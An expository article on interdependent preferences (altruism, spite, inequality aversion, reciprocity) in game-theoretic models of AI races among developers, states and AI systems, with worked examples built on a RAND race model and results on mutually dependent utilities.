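# Interdependent preferences in models of competition and cooperation among AI developers, states and AI systems

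## Games, payoffs and the assumption of independent preferences

Interdependent preferences are preferences that depend partly on how somebody else fares. A parent with such preferences might give up money so that a child can have more. These preferences can also be hostile. *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (Sobel, 2005) describes a fired executive who spends six months sabotaging his old company's files, at some risk and no profit to himself. One explanation is that he is more satisfied when his former boss is worse off.

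Economists have mostly studied interdependent preferences in individual people. These preferences matter for advanced AI because researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to predict whether AI companies and governments will race each other or hold back. These predictions depend on payoffs, numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each side. Most modellers calculate a side's payoffs only from its own gains and losses, not its rival's. This is the assumption of independent preferences, and if it is wrong, a model can predict too much racing or too little.

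### Players, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The players can be people, firms, governments or computer programs. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Game theorists usually predict that a game will end in a Nash equilibrium, but it can be one that all the players dislike.

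The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the research organisation RAND and had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row. In the story later attached to it, police hold two robbers in separate cells and offer each a deal for confessing. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, each robber gets a payoff of 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess. If only one confesses, that robber gets 3 and the other gets 0. Confessing therefore brings a robber 3 instead of 2 if the other stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other confesses. So both confess and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by staying silent.

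Whether a game is a prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of its four payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels them temptation (T, for defecting alone), reward (R, for cooperating together), punishment (P, for defecting together) and sucker (S, for cooperating alone), and defines the dilemma by T > R > P > S.

If R is larger than T, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. A fable from Rousseau illustrates this game. Two hunters can take a stag together, worth 4 to each, but either can go after a hare instead, worth 3, and leave the other with nothing. Each hunter wants to stay if the other will stay, and to desert otherwise. Philosophers call this a stag hunt or a trust game, and writers on AI races often call it a coordination game. Its outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

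### What a payoff number may contain

The word "payoff" can mean either a material payoff or a utility. A material payoff is something a player personally gains or loses, such as a robber's prison sentence. A utility represents everything the player cares about in an outcome, and the numbers in a properly specified game are utilities. The two rank outcomes the same way only if the player cares about nothing except their own material payoff.

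The Stanford version of the story stipulates at the start that both robbers care far more about their own freedom than about their accomplice. If each robber instead valued the other's freedom exactly as much as their own and added the two material payoffs, mutual silence would score 4 for each, a lone confession 3 and mutual confession 2. Each robber would then do better by staying silent, whatever the other did.

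People sometimes say this refutes the gloomy analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that "a grave misunderstanding", because robbers with such feelings are playing a different game. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, make the same point about the theory as a whole, writing that "No modification of game theory is needed" to include non-material motives. In their formula, a player's utility is its own selfish payoff plus a weight (in effect, a concern weight) times the other player's selfish payoff. They note that standard theory sets this weight to zero. Sobel adds that selfishness is undefined in an abstract game until the modeller specifies who receives what in each outcome.

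Players also do not have to be selfish to face a prisoner's dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both give to the climate, each fund scores 40,000. If both clean streets, each scores 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first scores 50,000 and the second 20,000. The payoffs again follow the order T > R > P > S, although neither fund wants anything for itself. The usual assumption is therefore better called "independent" than "selfish", because a fund can be wholly charitable and still not care whether the other fund gets what it wants.

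If utility can include any motive, a modeller can explain away every failed prediction by revising the utilities afterwards. Economists often respond by inferring utilities only from the choices people actually make. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has objected that many of the necessary choices never occur. For instance, a player who moves first in a game chooses a move but never chooses directly among the final outcomes. Hausman's objection seems hard to get around, so modellers have to state the players' motives in advance and risk being wrong.

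Independence is the simplest assumption about motives, but it is often wrong for people. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. If both care only about their own money, the second person should accept any positive offer, so the first should offer almost nothing. In the experiments that Sobel reviews, offers below a fifth of the sum are rare, more than half of offers are typically between 40 and 50 percent, and people sometimes refuse positive offers. Governments and companies may not behave like the people in these experiments. But independence is still a hypothesis about the players, and game theory itself gives no reason to believe it.

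Modellers also have a practical reason to assume independent preferences. A utility function ranks outcomes for a single player and, when outcomes involve chance, measures how strongly that player prefers one to another. Standard game theory never compares one player's utilities with another's. A model in which one side minds its rival's losses half as much as its own needs a common unit for both sides' losses, and it is not clear what that unit would be for two governments.

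### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, built a model simple enough to show exactly where independence comes in. Two countries, such as the United States and China, each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Four quantities describe the rest:

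- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology afterwards. It is positive, and the argument needs it to be smaller than A.
- x is the chance that the slower country gets there first when only one accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

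These give each country the following expected payoffs.

| This country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival stays at baseline. Subtracting the top left entry from the one below it gives the gain from accelerating alone:

(1 − x)A + xB − c − (0.5A + 0.5B) = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

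A country that accelerates alone gains g − c, where g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The term g is the increase in the country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second.

If the rival accelerates, this country incurs c whatever it does, so c cancels out of the comparison and the gain from accelerating too is g. Because g is always positive, accelerating is always the best response in this case.

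If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, then g = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The payoffs for a low and a high shared cost are as follows.

| What happens | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |

With c = 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.6, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 6 each. With c = 3, a country that accelerates alone loses 1.4, and the game is a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. The game changes from one type to the other when c equals g.

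In the second game, a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects to gain g − qc from accelerating, so it should hold back only if q is greater than g/c. It must be at least 53 percent confident in the rival if c = 3, but only 16 percent confident if c = 10. If c = 1, no degree of confidence is enough. Raising the stakes therefore never removes the racing equilibrium from this model, but it makes restraint reasonable for a less trusting government. Abraham and colleagues accordingly emphasize ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

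Racing remains an equilibrium at every value of c because the example subtracts c whenever any country accelerates, even if the cautious country wins. That assumption is debatable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead make the danger depend on the winner's safety policy. If c likewise applied in the example only when an accelerating country wins, the gain from joining a race would be g − xc, or 1.6 − 0.3c. This is negative once c exceeds about 5.3, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues find a similar region, which they call Safe Harmony, in their own model, where all states are self-interested.

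Other models of self-interested states point the opposite way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the second mover has no chance of controlling the technology. In that race, a greater shared danger deters nobody and widens the range of conditions under which a country will deploy a system with negative expected value. Self-interested states may therefore either hold back or race, depending on what the loser gets, so a race between two countries is not evidence that they wish each other ill.

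Observed restraint is not evidence of goodwill either, because countries that care only about their own payoffs may also restrain themselves. Abraham and colleagues also study a version played over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in each round and the countries earn interim returns until it does. If the chance of no AGI in a given round is 0.9, c = 1, and each country commits to one pace for the duration, then mutual restraint is an equilibrium, unlike in the one-shot dilemma, as long as its interim return exceeds the interim return from accelerating alone by more than about 0.07 (0.6 × 0.1/0.9).

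### Linked fortunes without linked preferences

In the RAND model, as in any game, each country's material payoff depends on the other's choice, and here the effect is large. B is what a country gains from its rival's success, and c is the harm its rival can do to it. With c = 1, the payoff of a country that stays at baseline falls from 6 to 3.4 when its rival accelerates. It loses 1.6 through worse odds of coming first and 1 through the shared danger.

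The countries' preferences are still independent. If coming second were worth −50 to the rival instead of 2, the first country's utilities would not change. It would have no reason to hold back out of pity or to press on for the pleasure of winning. It might change its strategy, but only because it expected the rival to act differently.

This distinction is easy to miss in a formula. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms, each with a profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A firm in this model minds its rival's capability only because it lowers the firm's profit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each of two competing economies a "security utility" equal to its own capability minus a coefficient times its rival's. This could mean that the rival's capability endangers the country, or that the country values being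 ahead in itself. The difference would matter if someone found a reliable defence against the danger, because a country that only wanted to be safe would then stop minding how capable its rival was. The enmity term in some race models, which measures how much worse a rival's success is than one's own, can be read in the same two ways.

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, and they list eleven ways in which later work could change its assumptions, including unequal payoffs, private information and more than two players. None of the eleven lets a country care how its rival fares. They had already assumed independent preferences when they defined A as the expected benefits of developing and adopting the technology and B as the benefits of adopting it second, and they do not flag this assumption in the algebra that follows.

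### Developers, states and AI systems as players

Treating a player as one agent with one utility function is a simplification even for a person, and a bigger one for the players in these models.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that AI companies maximise profit and that a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Under these assumptions, a low risk of disaster leads to racing, and a high risk leads to what they call pacing, in which the leader pauses for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria. They remark that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies counted any of the losses to society. Real companies have founders, investors and employees who may disagree about whether to count those losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea of treating corporations and governments as sets of "subagents"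 whose conflicts are often visible to the public.

In models of competition between states, the first problem is identifying the players. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries steer their firms, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. Foreign observers may not distinguish between the companies and the state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Governments also don't have consistent preferences over time. Roussel and colleagues concede that a ruling party facing an election every four years has its own game to play, which can pull policy away from the country's long-term interest.

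It is uncertain whether AI systems have a stable set of preferences to model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to the choices of seven language models on four topics, and the rankings predicted further choices correctly about 94 percent of the time. In this respect the models resemble players with utility functions, although the paper's title suggests that such preferences do not always carry over into behaviour. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that a model's preferences depend on the persona, or character, it is simulating, so it is unclear whether the player is the model or the character.

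A system that acts for a person must also work out what the person wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six language models put numbers on people's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Software also differs from firms and governments in ways the standard theory does not allow for. An AI agent may have to play against a copy of itself, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, or may be able to read its opponent's code before it chooses.

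## The kinds of link between preferences

Most links between preferences fit one formula, in which u₁ and u₂ are the two players' material payoffs and w is player 1's concern weight:

U₁ = u₁ + w·u₂

If w is positive, player 1 is altruistic and will give something up so that player 2 gains. If w is negative, player 1 is spiteful and will give something up so that player 2 loses. If w is zero, player 1 has independent preferences. The kinds of link differ mainly in what determines w, which can be a fixed number or depend on who is ahead, what the other player is like, or what the other player seems to intend.

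Sobel sorts these links into two kinds. Players with stable interdependent preferences have a fixed ranking of final outcomes that takes account of other players' payoffs. Players with "intrinsic reciprocity" change their ranking depending on the game and how they expect the other player to behave.

### Concern for another's payoff or utility

The formula goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who supposed in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that a bargainer with some sympathy for the other side would maximise P + λΠ, where P is the bargainer's own utility, Π is the other's, and λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". He placed most people between egoism and utilitarianism. For them, a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction" of their own, and the fraction shrinks with social distance. As sympathy grows, the range of bargains that two people might settle on narrows towards the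 one with the largest total utility. If two AI companies dividing a supply of chips had more sympathy for each other, they would have a smaller range of divisions to bargain over.

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes John Ledyard's version as the simplest of the modern models. It covers any number of players, and each player values its own payoff plus the sum of everyone else's payoffs multiplied by one fixed weight. With two players and a weight of −1, a player cares only about the size of its lead.

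The RAND model of a race between two countries shows what the weight does. In that model, a country that accelerates alone gains g from better odds of coming first and loses c from the shared danger. Its rival loses both g and c. A country with concern weight w therefore gains

g(1 − w) − c(1 + w)

by accelerating alone. Altruism makes winning less attractive, because the rival loses, and makes the danger count for more, because the rival suffers from it too. Spite does the reverse. The gain is zero when w = (g − c)/(g + c).

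In the earlier example, g was 1.6. With c = 1, the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and the threshold is 0.6/2.6, or about 0.23. A country that values its rival's payoff at more than about 23 percent of its own will hold back if the rival does. Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, derive this threshold for any symmetric prisoner's dilemma as (T − R)/(R − S). With c = 3, the game was a coordination game, and the threshold is about −0.30. If both countries are spiteful enough to give the other's payoff a weight below this, each accelerates regardless of what the other does, and the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

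Moderate altruism does not remove the racing equilibrium. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c anyway, and joining the race moves g from the rival to this country. This is worth g(1 − w), which is positive whenever w is below 1. Two countries with a weight of 0.5 would therefore still have to trust each other to avoid racing.

A player can also care about the other's utility instead of its material payoff:

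U₁ = u₁ + w·U₂

The difference matters when player 2 cares about something besides its own gains. Suppose a developer gives up $50 million in revenue to delay a product it considers unsafe, and thinks the delay is well worth it. An investor who cares about the developer's material payoff counts the delay as a loss and may press for a release, while one who cares about the developer's utility is glad of the delay. If two players each care about the other's utility, a rise in one's utility raises the other's, which in turn raises the first's again.

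### Inequality and standing

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike inequality in either direction:

U₁ = u₁ − α·max(u₂ − u₁, 0) − β·max(u₁ − u₂, 0)

The α term applies when player 1 is behind and the β term when player 1 is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player who is behind and has α = 4 will pay a dollar to make the other lose $1.25. A player with both values has a concern weight w of 1 towards those who have less and −0.8 towards those who have more.

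How this dislike of inequality affects a race depends on when the countries compare payoffs. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and c = 1, a country that compares expected payoffs before the race sees that accelerating alone would put it 3.2 ahead (6.6 against 3.4). Guilt subtracts 0.8, leaving 5.8, so it prefers the 6 it gets from mutual restraint. But in the RAND model one country always wins and ends up 8 ahead. If the country compares payoffs after the race, the difference between winning and losing grows from 8 to 10, because it minds being behind more than it minds being ahead. It then gains 1 by accelerating alone, where an indifferent country would gain only 0.6. The same dislike of inequality can therefore either stop a race or speed it up. With a fixed concern weight, the timing of the comparison doesn't change the prediction.

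It is also unclear how many people have such preferences. In experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin that Capraro and colleagues review, inequality aversion was consistent with 75 percent of the data and narrow self-interest with 68 percent. Putting positive weight on everyone's payoff, with at least as much on people who have less than oneself as on people who have more, was consistent with 97 percent. This last category is broad, which is probably part of the reason it fits more of the data.

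A player who cares about standing wants to be ahead. The simplest formula adds a bonus for the size of the lead:

U₁ = u₁ + s(u₁ − u₂), with s greater than 0

With only two players, concern for standing is the same as fixed spite with w = −s/(1 + s). With three or more, the two differ if standing means rank. A developer that wants first place on a public benchmark gains nothing when the company in tenth place scores worse, but a developer that is spiteful towards all its rivals does gain. Between states, the corresponding motive is a concern for relative gains.

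Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but leave them out because such people have almost no effect on the equilibria of the experiments in question. That reason doesn't apply to a race. With c = 3 and s = 0.5, accelerating alone is worth 4.6 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 6.2, more than the 6 from mutual restraint.

Standing is also hard to define. Sobel discusses a model by Gertrud Fremling and Richard Posner in which people spend money to gain status. In their examples, status can come from conspicuous spending or conspicuous thrift, and Sobel suspects that a modeller could redefine status afterwards to fit any observation. A developer may also want first place only because customers follow the rankings. Its preferences are then independent, because it cares about the ranking only for the effect on its own material payoff.

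### Attitudes that depend on the other's attitude

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, lets the weight depend on the characters of both players. Each player has an altruism coefficient, a, between −1 and 1, and player 1's concern weight is

w = (a₁ + λa₂)/(1 + λ)

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly players respond to each other's character. If λ is 0, the weight is fixed, as in Ledyard's model.

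A mildly altruistic developer with a₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 has a concern weight of 0.3 when facing a rival with a₂ = 0.5, but a weight of 0 when facing a spiteful rival with a₂ = −0.4. If the two developers' payoffs were those of the RAND example with c = 1, the developer would be willing to match the altruistic rival's restraint but would race the spiteful one.

Levine needed λ because a fixed weight did not fit experiments with the ultimatum game. The rate at which people refused low offers implied a certain amount of spite in the population. Proposers came from the same population, so the fixed-weight model predicted that they would be spiteful too and demand substantially more than they did.

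In Levine's model, players know their own coefficient but have to infer the other player's from its behaviour, so every move is also a signal. If a developer publishes a costly safety technique, others may think it is altruistic and treat it better, which gives a selfish developer a reason to publish too.

### Reciprocity and intentions

In Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), a player's attitude towards another depends on what it thinks the other is trying to do. Player 1 judges this from what it expects player 2 to do and what it thinks player 2 expects player 1 to do. For example, accelerating AI development is hostile if a country expects the other to hold back, but may be self-defence if it accelerates because it expects the other to do the same.

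Rabin gives each action a kindness score, which is the payoff a player gives the other minus an equitable payoff, divided by the full range of payoffs the player could have given. The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least the player could give, leaving out choices that are needlessly bad for both. In the RAND example with c = 1, a country whose rival stays at baseline can leave that rival with 6 by showing restraint or 3.4 by accelerating. The equitable payoff is 4.7, so restraint scores (6 − 4.7)/2.6 = 0.5 and acceleration scores −0.5.

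A player's utility is then its material payoff plus the other's perceived kindness times (1 + its own kindness). If both countries expect restraint, holding back is worth 6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 and accelerating is worth 6.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.85, so each country accelerates. If every material payoff were a fifth smaller, the values would be 5.55 and 5.53, and each would hold back. This agrees with Rabin's general result that kindness and hostility affect the outcome when material stakes are small, while with large stakes the equilibria are roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria. On this model, goodwill would have little effect on a race for AGI if governments think the stakes are enormous. But the calculation also depends on how many units of material payoff a point of kindness is worth, and nobody knows that for a government.

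The best evidence for this kind of link comes from experiments that change only the options a player turned down. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) describes one by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher. People were more likely to accept a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves if the proposer's only alternative was 10 and 0 than if it was 5 and 5. The payoffs from accepting and refusing were the same in both cases, so a fixed ranking of payoffs cannot explain the difference. Capraro and Perc conclude that no social preference model can explain it, but this seems too strong, because in Levine's model choosing 8 and 2 over an equal split is a sign of worse character than choosing it over 10 and 0. Similarly, a developer might forgive a rival whose model leaked but retaliate against one that chose an early release.

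Segal and Sobel show that, under a few assumptions about how players rank their own strategies, a player's preferences can be represented by a weighted sum of both players' payoffs. The weight on the opponent's payoff can vary with the opponent's strategy and, under further assumptions, rises when that strategy is nicer. A strategy might count as nicer if it gives the player a higher best possible payoff, or a higher worst one. In the RAND example, a rival that stays at baseline is nicer in both senses. In other games it is less clear which strategy is nicer, and Sobel concedes that the theory makes few definite predictions until someone specifies how the weight is set.

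Reciprocity can also trap players in an outcome that is bad for both. Sobel's example is a couple choosing between a fight and the opera, but it applies equally to two developers choosing between incompatible safety standards. Sharing a standard gives 2 to the developer that prefers it and 1 to the other, and a mismatch gives both nothing. Suppose each developer puts a weight of 0.8 on the other's payoff when it expects agreement, and −0.8 when it expects the other to insist on its own standard. If both expect a mismatch, switching to the other's standard is worth 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 from not switching. Each developer would rather have no common standard than reward the other's stubbornness, although both would be materially better off sharing either one.

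### What can be mistaken for linked preferences

One side's action can affect the other's payoff even when both sides' preferences are independent, as in the RAND model. A useful test for interdependent preferences is whether a player cares about a change in the other player's material payoff when its own stays the same.

Two sides can also want the same thing for separate reasons, without having to care about each other. For example, two developers may both want more safety research because each would lose customers after a serious AI accident. Preferences took this form in the early economic models of public goods that Capraro and colleagues describe, where a person's utility depended on their own consumption and on the total that everyone contributed. In these models, if the government taxes a contributor one dollar and spends it on the public good, the contributor gives one dollar less.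 Studies found that this did not happen, so economists added a "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving itself.

How people respond to others' contributions can help to tell their motives apart. Sobel notes that altruists should give less when others give more, because the need is smaller, while people who feel obliged to reciprocate should give more. In experiments, people tend to give more. If a developer increased its safety spending after a rival did, reciprocity would therefore explain this better than simple altruism or a shared interest in safety.

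In auction theory, bidders have "interdependent values" when one bidder's information bears on what the item is worth to another. These differ from interdependent preferences because a bidder can learn from a rival without caring how the rival fares. Suppose an AI company values a data centre at $100 million, then lowers its estimate to $70 million after learning that a rival bidder's engineers found the power supply unreliable. Its estimate has changed, but it still doesn't care how the rival fares. Similarly, a developer in a race that pauses after a rival pauses may be returning a favour, or it may suspect that the rival found something dangerous.

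A selfish player may also hold back because it expects retaliation. Sobel calls this instrumental reciprocity. Suppose the two countries face the payoffs for c = 1 every year, and each will accelerate forever once the other has accelerated. A selfish country that breaks the truce gains 0.6 once and loses 1 in every later year. It therefore keeps the truce if the chance of another year is at least 37.5 percent, and breaks it if the chance is lower. A country with a fixed concern weight above 0.23 would hold back even in the last year if it expected its rival to hold back too.

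How a player retaliates is another clue to its motives. A selfish player punishes only if it gains something later, so it usually wants others to know who did it. The fired executive in Sobel's example could expect no later gain from his old company, and someone who simply wanted to hurt his former boss would have no reason to reveal his part in the sabotage.

Restraint can also come from a personal rule. Capraro and Perc cite experiments in which many people told the truth even when a lie would have earned both players the same extra amount. Neither selfishness nor concern for the other player's payoff explains this honesty. Capraro and Perc argue that these people follow their own idea of what is right, so unselfish behaviour alone doesn't show that someone has linked preferences.

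### Hard cases

A state may fear a rival's victory only because it expects the winner to attack. Its preferences are then still independent, but the expected attack lowers its own payoff from coming second, which is B in the RAND model. Suppose the fear lowers B from 2 to −2, which raises the difference between first and second place from 8 to 12. A spiteful state with w = −0.5 and no such fear also values first place 12 more than second, so the two states would seem equally determined to win.

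But they respond differently to a shared danger. If c = 3, the fearful state gains 2.4 from better odds by accelerating alone but loses 3 from the danger, so it will hold back if its rival does. The spiteful state takes some satisfaction in the harm to its rival, so it counts the danger as only 1.5 and accelerates. Warnings about a common catastrophe should therefore work better on frightened governments than on hostile ones.

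A developer that wants AI to be safe, whoever builds it, also has independent preferences towards its rival, as long as it doesn't care how much the rival earns from the safe system. It may care a great deal about the public, but the public is not a player in the race. Sobel points out that modellers have to decide whose welfare counts, and that in experiments they usually assume people care about the other participants but not about the experimenter who pays them.

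Such a developer may still behave like an altruist. If a rival's success is worth 9 to it and its own is worth 10, g falls to 0.2, and a shared loss of only 1 is enough to make it hold back when its rival does. This depends on the developer believing that its rival would build AI safely, so two developers with the same wish will race if each thinks the other is careless.

The last case is an AI system that serves an altruistic user. Suppose the user has a concern weight of 0.3 towards a supplier, and the system has to decide whether to insist on a rush delivery that would save the user $100 but cost the supplier $400. The user would rather not insist, because 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −20. A system that serves the user's whole utility takes on the user's concern for the supplier and doesn't insist, whereas one that counts only the user's money would.

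If the system's designers also gave it its own concern weight of 0.3 for the supplier, it would count the supplier's interests twice. For a rush that costs the supplier $250, the user would want to insist, since 100 − 0.3 × 250 = 25. The system would calculate 100 − 0.6 × 250 = −50 and would not insist. To test whether a system has its own concern for the supplier, one can tell it that the user no longer cares about the supplier and see whether it still makes concessions.

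## When each side cares about the other's satisfaction

If two players each care about the other's utility, neither utility can be calculated alone. Let u₁ and u₂ be their material payoffs and b the weight each puts on the other's utility:

U₁ = u₁ + b·U₂

U₂ = u₂ + b·U₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = u₁ + b·u₂ + b²·U₁, so

U₁ = (u₁ + b·u₂)/(1 − b²)

and the same with the players swapped for U₂. With b = 0.5 and material payoffs of 10 and 4, the utilities are 16 and 12.

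The division by 1 − b² comes from feedback between the players' utilities. If b = 0.5 and player 1 gains 1 unit, player 2's utility rises by 0.5, which raises player 1's by another 0.25, and so on. The increases shrink, and player 1's utility rises by about 1.33 in total. With b = 0.9, the total is about 5.3.

This feedback makes both players' feelings more intense but doesn't change what they choose, because it multiplies a player's utility from every outcome by the same number. A player with b = 0.5 ranks outcomes exactly as if it had a concern weight of 0.5 on the other's material payoff. The feedback has more effect when a third player is involved. If a company cares about a partner and the partner cares about a supplier, the company's utility depends on how the supplier fares, even if the company doesn't know the supplier exists.

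### When the equations break down

With b = 2, the formula gives absurd results. U₁ becomes −(u₁ + 2u₂)/3, so material payoffs of 10 and 4 give utilities of −6 and −8. Both players would be happier if both earned less, even though each values its own earnings and the other's satisfaction. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, take this example from the economist David Pearce, who traced the problem to the feedback between the players' utilities. If player 1 loses 1 unit, player 2's utility falls by 2, which lowers player 1's by another 4, and the losses keep growing. Players reacting to each other would therefore never reach the formula's values, even though those values satisfy both equations.

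Some systems have no solution. If b = 1 and both material payoffs are 1, each player has to be exactly 1 unit happier than the other, which is impossible. Other systems have two solutions. In an example from *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* (Vásquez and Weretka, 2020), each player's utility is the square root of the other's, so both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1. The same two people could both be happy or both be miserable, and their circumstances don't determine which.

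The safe range for b also shrinks as the group grows. Suppose five developers have the same material payoff u, and each puts a weight of b on the utility of each of the other four. Each developer's utility is then u/(1 − 4b), which is 5u if b = 0.2 but −5u if b = 0.3. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) gives general conditions for such systems to be well behaved. Roughly, the absolute values of the weights each player puts on the others should add up to less than 1, after a suitable rescaling of the utilities.

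### Why love and hate can both be efficient

Ray and Vohra studied games in which a player's utility depends only on its own action and the other players' utilities. In the two equations above, this would mean that u₁ depends only on what player 1 does and u₂ only on what player 2 does. The players could then affect each other only by being happy or unhappy. Ray and Vohra add three conditions, which have to hold for every combination of actions:

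- Each player's utility varies continuously with the others' utilities, without jumps.
- Exactly one set of utilities satisfies all the equations.
- The feedback is bounded, so that if someone starts with very large utilities (positive or negative) and puts them through the equations, smaller ones come out.

The second and third conditions also have to hold within every smaller group when the utilities of everyone outside it are fixed.

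Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning no other combination of actions would make one player better off without making another worse off. This is true whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both.

This is surprising, because games in which players affect each other often have equilibria that are bad for everyone. The linear case shows how it can happen. Suppose two players hate each other, with b = −0.5. Player 1's action affects only u₁, so it maximizes u₁, and player 2 does the same with u₂. Any other combination of actions lowers u₁ by d₁ ≥ 0 and u₂ by d₂ ≥ 0. Player 1 prefers the change only if its pleasure at the other's loss, 0.5d₂, exceeds d₁. Player 2 prefers it only if 0.5d₁ exceeds d₂. They can't both prefer it, because d₁ would then have to be less than 0.25d₁, which is impossible when d₁ ≥ 0.

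The result fails when hatred is stronger. In a counterexample that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom, Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy up to 1 unit of whiskey and hate each other with b = −2. Solving the equations gives U₁ = (2u₂ − u₁)/3, so drinking seems to make each man worse off. In equilibrium neither drinks and both get 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank. The equations have a unique solution here, but the feedback between the two men's utilities is unbounded.

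The general proof can't rely on straight lines. Suppose an equilibrium gives two players a utility of 5 each, and another pair of actions would give them 6 each. Ray and Vohra first show that a player gains by changing only its own action exactly when it would gain with the other's utility held fixed. Neither player can gain by changing its action alone at an equilibrium, so each player's action in the better pair must give that player at most 5 when the other's utility is held at 5.

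The next step is to fix the actions at the better pair and try different utilities for player 1. At 6, player 2's equation yields 6, and at 5 it yields at most 5. By continuity, it yields exactly 5 at some trial value that is at least 5 but less than 6. When player 2's utility is 5, player 1's equation yields at most 5, which is no more than that trial value. But at a very low trial value, the bound on feedback ensures that player 1's equation yields at least the trial value. Somewhere between these two trial values, player 1's equation therefore yields exactly the trial value, so the same actions have a second set of utilities. That contradicts uniqueness, so the better pair of actions cannot exist. For larger groups, Ray and Vohra fix the utilities of some players and repeat the argument for the rest.

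Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, found a weaker condition for games with smooth utility functions. In the linear case, where two players put weights a and b on each other's utility, efficiency requires only that ab is less than 1, whereas Ray and Vohra's bound requires both weights to lie between −1 and 1. The result therefore still holds if one player likes the other and is disliked in return, however strong the feelings, because ab is then negative.

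Heifetz and colleagues also show that these games are unusual because, in equilibrium, a small change in what the others do gives no player a reason to change its own action. The players therefore have almost no reason to act strategically, even though they have strong feelings about each other.

### Why a race doesn't qualify

A prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium that is worse for both players than mutual cooperation, so it can't meet all of Ray and Vohra's conditions. It can still be forced into a form where each player's utility depends on their own action and the other's utility. For a dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they give a cooperating player a utility of 9 minus twice the other's utility, and a defecting player 6 minus twice the other's. These formulas reproduce the payoffs in all four outcomes. For example, two cooperators get 9 − 2 × 3 = 3 each.

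But hatred this strong makes the feedback unbounded. To restore the bound, Ray and Vohra remove the hatred once the other's utility passes a threshold. This breaks continuity, because a cooperator's utility jumps from 0 to 4.5 at the threshold. In any version without a jump, either the feedback is unbounded or there is no unique solution.

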